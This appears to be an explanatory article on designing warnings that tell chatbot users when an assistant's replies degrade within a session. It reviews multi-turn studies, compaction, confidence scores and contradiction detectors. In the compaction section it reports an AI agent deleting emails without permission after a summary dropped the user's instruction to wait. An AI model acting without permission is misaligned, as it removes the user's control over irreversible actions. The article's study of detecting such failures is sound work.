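# Designing warnings that tell users when an AI assistant's reliability is degrading

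## What is a within-session reliability warning?

A within-session reliability warning is a signal that an AI assistant shows during a conversation when its replies have become less trustworthy. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chat programs built on large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Their answers can get worse over a long conversation while the prose stays just as fluent. *Chatsparent* (2026) describes an experimental chat interface motivated by the complaint that current chatbots give users little sign of when this happens.

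Suppose a bookkeeper wants a spreadsheet formula that adds up each client's overdue invoices. Her first message asks for the basic sum. Her third adds a requirement: leave out any invoice with "disputed" in column F. The assistant writes

`=SUMIFS(D:D, B:B, H2, C:C, "<"&TODAY(), F:F, "<>disputed")`

which adds the amounts in column D where the client matches, the due date has passed and nobody is contesting the bill. A few messages go by on formatting and blank cells. In the ninth she asks for the totals in euros, which sit in column G, and gets

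`=SUMIFS(G:G, B:B, H2, C:C, "<"&TODAY())`

The formula now has the right currency but no longer includes the dispute condition. It runs without an error, and the reply is as brisk and friendly as the earlier ones and doesn't mention the change. After three more exchanges about rounding and a column header, twelve in all, she pastes the formula into her workbook and sends payment reminders to clients who are contesting their bills.

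### Turns, tokens and the context window

The twelve exchanges make up one session. Each is a turn, which *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) defines as a user's message together with the chatbot's response. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that 100 tokens equal about 75 English words.

The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can use when writing its next reply. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares it to a working memory, separate from what the model learned in training. The comparison is a little misleading, because the application resends the whole conversation at every turn, with the new message at the end. The window therefore fills as the session goes on, and the conversation shares the space with the developer's instructions, uploaded files and search results.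 According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for general users, the current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

The bookkeeper's session would take up a few thousand tokens, so her requirement from turn 3 was still in the context window, word for word, at turn 9. But text in the window can have little effect on the reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) had models update a summary, with citations, as new documents arrived each turn. In the summaries from turn 8, 20% of the citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from turns 2 and 3.

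Longer sessions can also become less reliable through compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise the conversation so far, and replaces the original turns with the summary. This lets the session continue, but Anthropic warns that it "may drop details". Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, written for developers, also recommends compaction as a way to keep the text short, "because response quality degrades as a conversation grows". Compaction can therefore both reduce degradation and cause it. Developers can choose to keep the latest turns verbatim and summarise only the older ones, but the summary may still omit requirements that the user stated once, early on, and then took for granted.

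Within-session degradation is a fall in the quality, consistency or safety of replies during one session, compared with replies to the same request made in a new session. The comparison separates problems caused by the session from those that would occur anyway. If the bookkeeper had put all her requirements into a single message in a new session and the assistant had still left out the dispute condition, the formula would have been just as wrong. But the session would not have been the cause, and a warning about it would have misled her.

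### Reliable and capable

In everyday speech, "reliable" can mean "usually right" or "predictable", but engineers distinguish the two. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car-making to assess AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It divides reliability into four parts, all independent of raw capability: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures cause.

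Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running the same task many times, taking the success rate *p*, and computing (2*p* − 1)². A task that succeeds on every run scores 1, as does a task that fails on every run, while a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. A user can plan around a model that always fails at currency conversion, but not around one that succeeds half the time. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

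For conversations, Laban and Hayashi use a simpler pair of measures. They run the same task ten times and score each run from 0 to 100:

- aptitude = the 90th-percentile score, which approximates the best case;
- unreliability = the 90th-percentile score minus the 10th-percentile score, which is the gap between good runs and bad ones.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" gives an example in which a model attempts ten tasks, ten times each. It averages 90% when each task arrives complete in one message, and 60% when the details arrive over several turns. It might reach that 60% by succeeding on every run of six tasks and failing on every run of the other four. Aptitude has then fallen from 90 to 60 and unreliability is zero, so trying again would not help. Or it might succeed on six or seven runs out of ten for nine of the tasks, and never on the tenth. Aptitude is then still 90, but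 unreliability has risen from 0 to 90, and a user who gets a bad reply has a decent chance of getting a good one by trying again.

Laban and Hayashi measured a decline in 15 models available by early 2025, and most of it came from unreliability. This is why "start a new session" is worth including in a warning.

### Disclaimers, confidence scores and status pages

Users already see several cautions that look like reliability warnings. The most familiar is the permanent disclaimer. In its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI cautions that "confidence isn't reliability" and asks users to verify quotations, data and technical information. This advice is sound, but it is the same at turn 2 and turn 9, so the bookkeeper cannot tell from it that something has changed.

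General warnings don't seem to change behaviour much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle wrong answers from AI, and reports that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. It cites an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues think that information about where a system tends to fail is more promising, though the evidence is still limited.

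A confidence score is a number or label on a single answer, such as "85% confident", so it varies from reply to reply. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the answers with that label are right. But it doesn't take the rest of the session into account. The formula from turn 9 correctly adds up overdue invoices in euros, so it could rightly get a high score as an answer to the message just before it. The user can see the fault only by comparing turn 9 with turn 3.

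People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that rested on the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Several switched between interpretations during one interview. Eight people is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the score's meaning isn't obvious. Scores tracked over a whole session might still be a good basis for a reliability warning, provided somebody decides how large a drop should trigger it.

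A service-status page shows all users the same report on whether the company's servers are working. It is useful in an outage, when users get error messages or no response. During the bookkeeper's session, the page would correctly have shown green, because the servers were responding promptly, although the formula they delivered was faulty. Even a status page that tracked answer quality would show an average over a huge number of conversations, so she could not use it to judge the reliability of her own.

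### Four outcomes, and what people do about them

A warning is either on or off, and the session either has or has not degraded, which makes four combinations.

| | The session has degraded | The session has not degraded |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: a notice at turn 9 that the new formula includes disputed invoices | False alarm: the same notice at turn 6, when the formula still excludes them |
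| **No warning** | Miss: turn 9 passes without a notice | Correct silence: turn 5 passes without a notice, and the formula is fine |

The same terms apply to other machines. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an experiment with sound cues in road scenes, counts a hazard without a cue as a miss and a cue without a hazard as a false alarm.

A warning can be correct but useless, and the table has no cell for this case. If the bookkeeper has already spotted the missing condition and is typing a correction, a notice about it counts as a hit under the warning's own rule but only gets in her way. Such a warning is called a nuisance alert. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of warnings that are correct. A designer can usually raise it by warning only on stronger evidence, but this leads to more misses.

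Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways in which people respond to a warning system. Compliance is acting when a warning comes, as when the bookkeeper sees the notice at turn 9 and rereads the formula. Reliance is trusting that all is well when no warning comes, as when she sees nothing at turn 10 and copies the formula without reading it. One can weaken without the other, because different errors damage them. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), reports that false alarms reduce compliance, because people start verifying each alarm before they act on it. Misses reduce reliance, and people go back to watching the machine themselves.

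"Over-reliance" has two meanings in this literature. Drnec and colleagues use it for relying too much on an alarm, so that a person stops monitoring because no alarm has sounded. In research on AI assistants, it means relying too much on the assistant itself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this definition, the bookkeeper who pastes in the faulty formula is over-relying on the assistant, even if she would sound sceptical of AI in a survey. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats over-reliance as a behaviour, usually unintentional, rather than a feeling.

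In a November 2026 experiment, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, participants made decisions with AI advice that got worse after the twentieth trial. Their score for advantageous moves fell from .696 over the ten trials before the change to .208 over the next five, then recovered only to .328 over the five after that. Their unaided first answers showed no comparable drop, so the damage occurred when they took the advice into account. Worse advice was bound to lower scores somewhat. The slow recovery is more telling, because by the last five trials participants had already seen several rounds of bad advice.

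The two kinds of over-reliance also reinforce each other. Without a warning system, the bookkeeper might have tested the formula on a few rows before using it. After eight turns in which the system correctly gave no warning, she has a reason to skip that test. Each error the system misses therefore does more harm than it would if she weren't expecting a warning.

### What a designer has to settle

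A warning's usefulness depends on what it detects. A gauge of how full the context window is would have stayed near zero throughout the bookkeeper's session, and a notice of compaction would never have appeared. A program that compared each new formula with a running list of her requirements could have caught the fault, but it would have needed extra computation and made some mistakes. *Chatsparent* instead computes a live index of "cognitive fatigue" from measurements made as the model generates each token.

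The designer must also decide when to warn. In the example, a warning is useful only in the short time between the ninth reply and the formula's entry into the workbook. If the system warns at the first faint sign, it will produce many false alarms, but if it waits for strong evidence, the warning may come after the reminders have gone out. The designer also needs a rule for switching the warning off. A common approach is hysteresis, which sets a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off, so that the warning does not flicker when the evidence hovers near a threshold.

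The form of a warning includes its place on the screen, its wording, and whether it has one level or several. A graded warning has levels that differ in urgency or in the probability of a fault. Wording may matter more than placement. The bookkeeper can't check anything specific if the warning is "This session may have become less reliable", but she can go straight to the fault if it is "this formula no longer excludes disputed invoices". If the system can only support the vaguer message, it can still include a remedy. Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then starting a new session with the result.

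The company that runs the assistant need not be the one that decides when to warn users. Elangovan and colleagues built a browser extension that sends each turn, with some recent history, to a second model, by default one from a different company. A small indicator under the reply shows whether that model found a problem. Users can adjust its sensitivity or pause it. The argument for an outside auditor is that AI companies profit from continued use, which is not always good for the user. In a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they were more aware of possible harms, though this did not necessarily change what they did.

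An outside auditor has only the transcript, while the company can also see when compaction occurs and what happens inside the model. Neither knows whether the formula is for a rough draft or for reminders that go out tonight, which is a good reason to let the user control at least the warning's sensitivity.

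## Do assistants become less reliable as a session goes on?

Assistants do worse on many tasks when the user gives the details over several turns instead of in one message. Researchers have measured this in arithmetic, database queries, tool use and, less consistently, programming. The loss varies widely with the model and with what the user does during the session, and at least one task shows none.

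### The same task in one message and in several

The main evidence comes from Laban and Hayashi, who took tasks that models already did well and split each into pieces they call shards. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, with at most one shard per turn. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user, choosing the shard that fits best at each turn and rephrasing it conversationally.

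A session ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards, so an assistant could guess wrong several times and still get full marks. Even with this lenient scoring, scores fell by an average of 39% compared with the original single message, across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries.

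Splitting a problem into shards might lose information, so the researchers also gave each model all the shards at once, as a bullet list. Scores were still 95.1% of the original level, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly, and most of the drop came from spreading the details over several turns.

Aptitude, the models' performance on their best runs, fell by only 16%. But unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, rose by 112%, to about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi trace this largely to premature answers. A model that has seen only the first shard tends to answer anyway, guessing the missing details. Its wrong answer then stays in the conversation, and later replies build on it. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

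Even a short session can cause the problem. In a smaller test, the researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight shards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two shards, and further splitting made little difference.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each token, made GPT-4o more reliable with a single message but not over several turns. With a single message, its unreliability dropped from 17.8 points to 2.8 as the temperature went from 1 to 0. Over several turns, it stayed at around 30 points even with both the assistant and the simulated user set to 0. Models aren't perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and one different token early on can change everything that follows.

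Recaps helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with everything in one message and 59.1 when the shards came one by one. The average was 65.3 when each message repeated all the earlier ones, and 76.6 when the user finished with a complete recap. The final recap recovered only about half the loss, presumably because the earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. This supports the advice to take the recap to a new session.

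Translation was the task without a loss. The simulated user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a ten-sentence German document, two sentences per turn, and they translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the news about melting changes the whole answer to the snowball problem.

Laban and Hayashi presented the study at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026, and other researchers have since built on it and criticised it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated users are too passive because they let the assistant's wrong assumptions stand. A real user who saw the assistant assume the wrong currency would probably correct it. But the simulated users also supply every detail eventually and never get confused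 or give up, so Laban and Hayashi expect the loss with real people to be larger. Their experiment is good evidence that models handle scattered information badly, but it doesn't measure what share of real sessions go wrong, and the precision of a warning depends on that share.

### Newer models, and users who change their minds

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (September 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 414 tasks adapted from Laban and Hayashi's collection. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, adds a common user behavior, suggesting an idea and then dropping it.

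In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. The table shows what the simulated user does in each version, the correct answer to the onion task, and the eight models' mean accuracy over all 414 tasks.

| What the user does | Correct answer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all the details in one message | $300 | 91.73% |
| Gives the details over several turns | $300 | 55.43% |
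| Also asks two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.00% |
| Also suggests 2 bags instead, then accepts the change | $150 | 49.88% |
| Also suggests 2 bags instead, then rejects the change | $300 | 47.37% |

Spreading out the details lowers accuracy by 36.30 points. The two questions lower it by another 4.43, though they are only about things like why the number of bags matters and don't change the task. The rejected suggestion lowers accuracy by 8.06 points, more than the questions do, even though the user has told the assistant to ignore it and the task is unchanged.

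Chen and colleagues examined answers that were right in the plain multi-turn version but wrong after the user made a suggestion and then rejected it, and found the rejected content in 59.63% of them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to work out how much more Jairus earns than Jenny over 20 tasks if he gets $0.80 a task and she gets $0.50. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected it, but the model used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. The true share of answers with this mistake is probably a little below 59.63%, because the check also counts replies that only mention the rejected value in an explanation.

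Programming is a partial exception. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 85% on code in every multi-turn version, including the one with rejected suggestions. Chen and colleagues think recent progress in conversational coding may be the reason. But Claude Sonnet 5, also a recent model, scored 88% on code when the user gave the details over several turns and 58% after the two harmless questions. The suggested change in the code tasks was always a new name for the function, so these scores are weak evidence of how models handle more complicated changes of plan.

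The database results call for some caution too, because something about the test itself may be holding the scores down. Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% when the details came over several turns. These models range from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Luna, and it would be odd for such different models to fail equally often.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found much smaller losses from late details alone in two kinds of task. When the simulated user held back some details and supplied them over two further turns, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 96% in arithmetic and from 80% to 76% in database queries. These sessions had three turns, while the onion problem takes at least four, which may explain some of the difference. The loss was larger in search tasks, which take many steps of looking things up. There, the same delay lowered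 GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%.

Changes of task lowered scores more in arithmetic. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% after the user had moved on twice to a related problem that reused some of the earlier facts, and 80.5% when the session also contained late details and revisions. Scores fall partly because models lose track of what the user wants. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 after each turn to state the user's current request, and a second model graded its answers. GPT-5.1 scored 98% in sessions with two late details and 82% in sessions with two changes of task.

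But restating the request doesn't always restore full performance. When Tack and colleagues restated the full current request at every turn in database sessions where the task changed, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. So by mid-2026, a strong model could usually handle a fact that arrived late in an easy problem, but it still had trouble when the conversation contained older material that no longer applied.

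### Follow-up questions in medicine and code

Some studies track quality turn by turn, which is closer to what a warning system would have to do. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested five models on 238 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients' questions. The models received the patients' questions one at a time, and GPT-4o graded each reply against the doctor's. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Errors also came in runs, with GPT-5 getting 38.6% of questions wrong straight after a wrong answer, compared with 6.3% after a correct one.

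Most of this apparent within-session degradation is probably due to follow-up questions being harder, which is what Munnangi and Savage conclude. They repeated the later questions with the doctors' replies in place of the models' own earlier ones. If the models' earlier mistakes had been lowering their scores, this change should have raised them. Scores instead fell further for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and only Claude Haiku clearly improved, by 3.6 points. The runs of errors could have a similar explanation, since a difficult case tends to produce several difficult questions.

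Even this control is inconclusive, because nobody asked a model the follow-up questions in a new session with the necessary background. The patients were also responding to a doctor, so some of their questions may refer to things the model never said. Still, the third answer deserves less trust than the first, whatever the cause. A warning might be useful here as long as it didn't advise the patient to start again, because a new session wouldn't make the question any easier.

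In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models break working code as they revise it. They gave six models 542 small Python tasks, each with the same eight turns. The model first wrote a function, then added checks on its input, made it accept numbers typed as text, added caching, and so on. After each turn, the researchers reran the original tests. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%. For five of the six models, the largest drop in a single turn came at turn 2 or 3.

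The researchers also classified 384 failures by hand. Forgetting, as with the bookkeeper's dispute condition, accounted for only 21.1%. In 55.7% of cases, the new code clashed with an earlier requirement, often because a new check rejected input the function was supposed to accept. This limits how much reminders can help. When Ma and colleagues listed all the earlier requirements before each turn, Llama 3.1 8B's final pass rate rose only from 31.6% to 35.8%. When they reran the old tests after each turn, and gave the model one more try from the last working version if something had broken, the rate rose to 47.3%.

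The six models are now old. The study also never gave a model all eight requests at once, so some of the loss may come from the task getting harder. But the tests detected the broken code whatever the cause, and a warning based on them could have identified the fault.

### When length itself is the problem

Models can also get worse just because the input is longer, even if the user explains everything at the outset. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) named this effect in *Context Rot*, a study for the database company Chroma. They made the input longer while keeping the tasks equally hard, and found that all 18 models they tested became less reliable, though at different rates. Anthropic's advice to compact long conversations suggests that newer models still have the problem.

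Context rot can't explain the losses from scattered details, because the conversations are too short. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), five small open models lost between 31% and 37% of their accuracy in arithmetic when the details came over several turns. These conversations averaged about five turns and fewer than 2,000 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window. Context rot and scattered details can occur together, for instance when a user keeps changing the instructions for a long report.

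Full-duplex speech models, which listen and talk at the same time, show the clearest decline over time. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated 90 conversations with each of four such models, on everyday topics and with a target length of ten minutes. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and relevance. PersonaPlex's average fell steadily from 4.90 in the first minute to 1.08 in the last. Raon-SpeechChat ended just as badly but held up until the last two or three minutes.

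The other two models mostly stopped answering. Moshi failed to respond in time on 12.7% of occasions in the eighth minute and 70.2% in the ninth. MiniCPM-o 4.5 still made sense when it spoke, with an average score above 4, but two thirds of its sessions ended early because it had stopped responding. For models like these, elapsed time could be a good basis for a warning, if the designer set the threshold separately for each model. However, these are publicly available research models, and commercial assistants' voice modes may behave differently.

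### Safeguards in long conversations

Safety behaviour, like accuracy, can weaken during a long session. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in acute distress, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened or after how many messages, so designers can't use the statement to set a threshold for a warning.

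OpenAI has since rated an updated GPT-5 over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures come from internal tests built around difficult cases, and OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind them, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

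The two statements also concern somewhat different faults. The 2025 concern was that safety training becomes less effective as a conversation gets longer. The 2026 update mainly helps ChatGPT notice when something a user said earlier changes the meaning of a later request. For example, a question that looks harmless on its own may be alarming after an hour of talk about self-harm.

This complicates the advice to start a new session. A new session clears away old mistakes in work on a spreadsheet formula, but if the user is in distress, it may also clear away the signs that should make the assistant careful. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" that carry such signs from one conversation to the next in rare, high-risk cases. A reliability warning that sent every user to a new chat would risk losing those signs, at least on a service without such summaries.

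### Can training remove the fault?

If the loss from scattered details comes from habits a model picked up in training, further training might remove both the loss and the need for a warning. *Found in Conversation* makes the best case for this. Chen, Wu and Leskovec start from the fact that the same model can solve the same problem when it gets all the details at once. Since the model already has the ability, it can serve as its own teacher.

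Their method has two stages. First, they train the model on example conversations in which the assistant holds back or asks for missing information, and answers only when it has everything. Then they run two copies of the model. The teacher copy, which stays fixed, gets all the shards in one message. The student copy gets them over several turns, along with its own earlier replies. At each token of the final answer, both copies assign probabilities to what could come next. Training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

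On arithmetic, the five models then reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. The low end sounds better than it is, because an untrained model already gets part of the way. The share of the gap that training closes is

(new multi-turn score − old multi-turn score) ÷ (old single-message score − old multi-turn score).

Phi-4, the largest of the five models, recovered (82.4 − 61.2) ÷ (89.4 − 61.2), or 75%, of the loss, which brought it to 92% of its single-message score. Llama 3.1 8B recovered all of its loss. With a little extra training, the models also recovered most of the loss in database queries and tool use. All five models are small, at 3 to 14 billion parameters. The simulated user was also cooperative and didn't change course, apart from one preliminary test with corrections.

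Training models to handle users' changes of mind has proved harder. The Intent-Eval team developed a similar method, Intent-OPSD, in which the teacher gets the user's final version of the task. They tested it on four models of up to 26 billion parameters, in arithmetic, code, database queries and tool use. Average multi-turn accuracy rose from 40.31% to 51.12%. Accuracy rose by 21.46 points in tool use and by much less in code. In sessions with rejected suggestions, the trained models still averaged only 38.57%, and Qwen3-8B's arithmetic accuracy fell from 37.86% to 23.30%.

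AI companies could apply the same idea to their larger models, and may already do so. They would then need to retune a reliability warning for each new model. If a company fixed the fault but kept the old warning, most of its alerts would be false alarms.

### What a session-length meter would miss

The easiest warning to build is a meter that counts turns or tokens, and some products already show notices about length. For text assistants, length may be the wrong variable to track. Intent-Eval separated length from content by adding eight user messages to each session of its plain multi-turn version. Accuracy fell by 8.13 points on average when the messages were harmless questions and by 20.77 when they were four suggestions, each followed by a rejection, though a turn counter would have given the same reading in both cases.

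A meter would also come too late for many users, since reliability can drop by the second turn. Someone translating a long document a few sentences at a time might get a false warning, at least until the text became long enough for context rot to matter.

It would make more sense to watch for the events that reduce reliability, such as a requirement added late, a suggestion the user drops, or a change of task. In the bookkeeper's session, the request for euros at turn 9 is one such event, because it made the assistant rewrite a formula that already included an earlier condition.

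But these events are only signs of risk, and the reply after one is often fine. In Tack and colleagues' arithmetic sessions, GPT-5.5 was still right 97% of the time after the user had revised the details twice, so a warning after every revision would have been wrong nearly every time. These events are better used to trigger a check of the reply, with a warning only if the check finds a fault.

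## Can a drop in reliability be detected while it is happening?

A drop in reliability is partly detectable while it is happening. Detectors can catch some faults as a model writes, including many made-up names and most badly repetitive text. Researchers have seldom tested whether these detectors can also catch a decline in reliability during a session, which is harder.

The table lists the possible signals in order of the access they need, from least to most. Anyone with the transcript can count turns, but only someone running the model can read its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing each token. The last column is an estimate of whether each signal would have caught the error in the bookkeeper's ninth formula, which dropped the condition about disputed invoices.

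| Signal | Access needed | Extra computing | Would it catch the missing condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session length, compaction | The application's own records | Almost none | No, the session was short |
| Signs in the dialogue | The transcript | Little for matching words, more for checking contradictions | Yes, if a program compared the two formulas |
| Stated confidence | Permission to ask the model another question | One short reply | Probably not |
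| Disagreement between samples | Permission to run the same request repeatedly | Several full replies | Only if some samples kept the condition |
| Activations | The model itself | Very little | Unknown |

Most studies score a detector by its AUROC, or AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad replies are, a detector with a high score can still give mostly false alarms when they are rare.

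### Session length and compaction

Conversation length is easy to measure and somewhat related to quality. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations in *SEQUOR*, using constraints from real ones. As the conversations grew, models became less accurate at following even a single constraint, with drops of more than 11%. But what the user says can matter more than the number of turns, so length is a weak signal by itself.

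Compaction is easier to act on because the application starts it, so its exact timing is known. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an AI agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it into a summary, and the agent received a scripted message to continue. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

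A warning at every compaction would have preceded an unauthorised deletion in 30 of the 100 sessions. Whether the other 70 warnings count as false alarms depends on whether the designer treats a lost instruction as a fault even when no harm follows. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and in 47 of those the agent happened to do no harm.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, in real coding sessions, compaction drops instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as specifications of what to build. The agent then keeps working towards the right goal, so the loss is hard for the user to notice.

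A more precise detector would check what the summary left out. In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for each constraint in the summary and found that only 17% survived on average. They also built a program that extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to the summary, and with it over 90% survived. An application with such a list could often restore a lost instruction instead of warning about it.

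### Signs in the dialogue

Users rarely report bad replies. In 40,000 sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) found only 65 clicks on "dislike", compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Software can find repeats with little computation by comparing the words of each message with those of the one before. But repeats are ambiguous, since someone who asks again for a company name may just want more options.

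Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how well users' messages reveal dissatisfaction. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies they found unsatisfying. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply, so random guessing would be right that often. The best detector had an average precision of about 33% across settings that catch few or many of the cases, so about two in three of its alerts would be wrong.

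A sudden change in how the user writes was one of the more useful clues to dissatisfaction. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and answered the first draft with "SHORTER". When one detection method could compare each message with the user's previous one, its average precision rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. But even a perfect detector of dissatisfaction would have missed the bookkeeper's problem, because she was happy with the ninth reply.

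Contradictions between the assistant's own replies are a more direct sign of the fault. *VISTA* (2025) describes a system that checks the claims in a conversation one by one, which is difficult because a contradiction may not be apparent from the claims alone. If an assistant mentions a brother in the city and later a brother out of town, there could be two brothers. Giving the checker the surrounding dialogue raised GPT-5's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of contradictions caught, by 61.2 points. One model caught 94.4% of the contradictions, but only 51.9% of its flags were correct. Half the test dialogues contained a contradiction, so it could have done about as well by flagging everything.

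A warning also has to come at the right turn. *DialFork* (2026) proposes a test of this: a detector receives a conversation one turn at a time and must decide after each turn whether the conversation has gone wrong. The score depends partly on how far the first flag is from the turn where the problem began.

Contradictions are easier to find when replies have a fixed form. A program could compare the bookkeeper's ninth formula with her third and detect that the condition on column F was missing. It would also have to read her messages, or it would raise a false alarm whenever she asked the assistant to remove a condition.

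### The model's stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in guessing games, where four open models received one clue per turn about a secret object or city. After each guess, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B guessed correctly 18.6% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 65.5 points on average.

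The researchers also checked whether confidence rises with the evidence or just with the length of the conversation. They replaced some clues with a filler exchange, in which the question was whether this was a valid hint and the answer was "Yes". P(True), an established method, measures confidence as the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. For Qwen2.5 72B in the city game, the filler raised this score from 52.0 to 66.6.

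Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose asking instead whether the clues so far are enough to establish the answer. With Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting score fell from 14.3 to 3.0 after filler and rose to 27.6 after a real clue, as it should. With Qwen2.5 72B, it fell in both cases. Both methods also need access to the model's token probabilities, which some services don't provide.

A model's confidence becomes less trustworthy when the user argues. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions and then sent it messages urging it to change its mind. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The error rose from 22.0 points on the first turn to 41.7 on the second for stated confidence, and from 6.4 to 26.4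 for a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Across three sets of questions, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where its token-based confidence score went up. A warning triggered by a fall in that score would have missed all of these errors.

### Disagreement between repeated samples

A model that is guessing may give different answers when it gets the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of uncertainty about meaning. The system samples several answers to the same question, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

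semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the groups.

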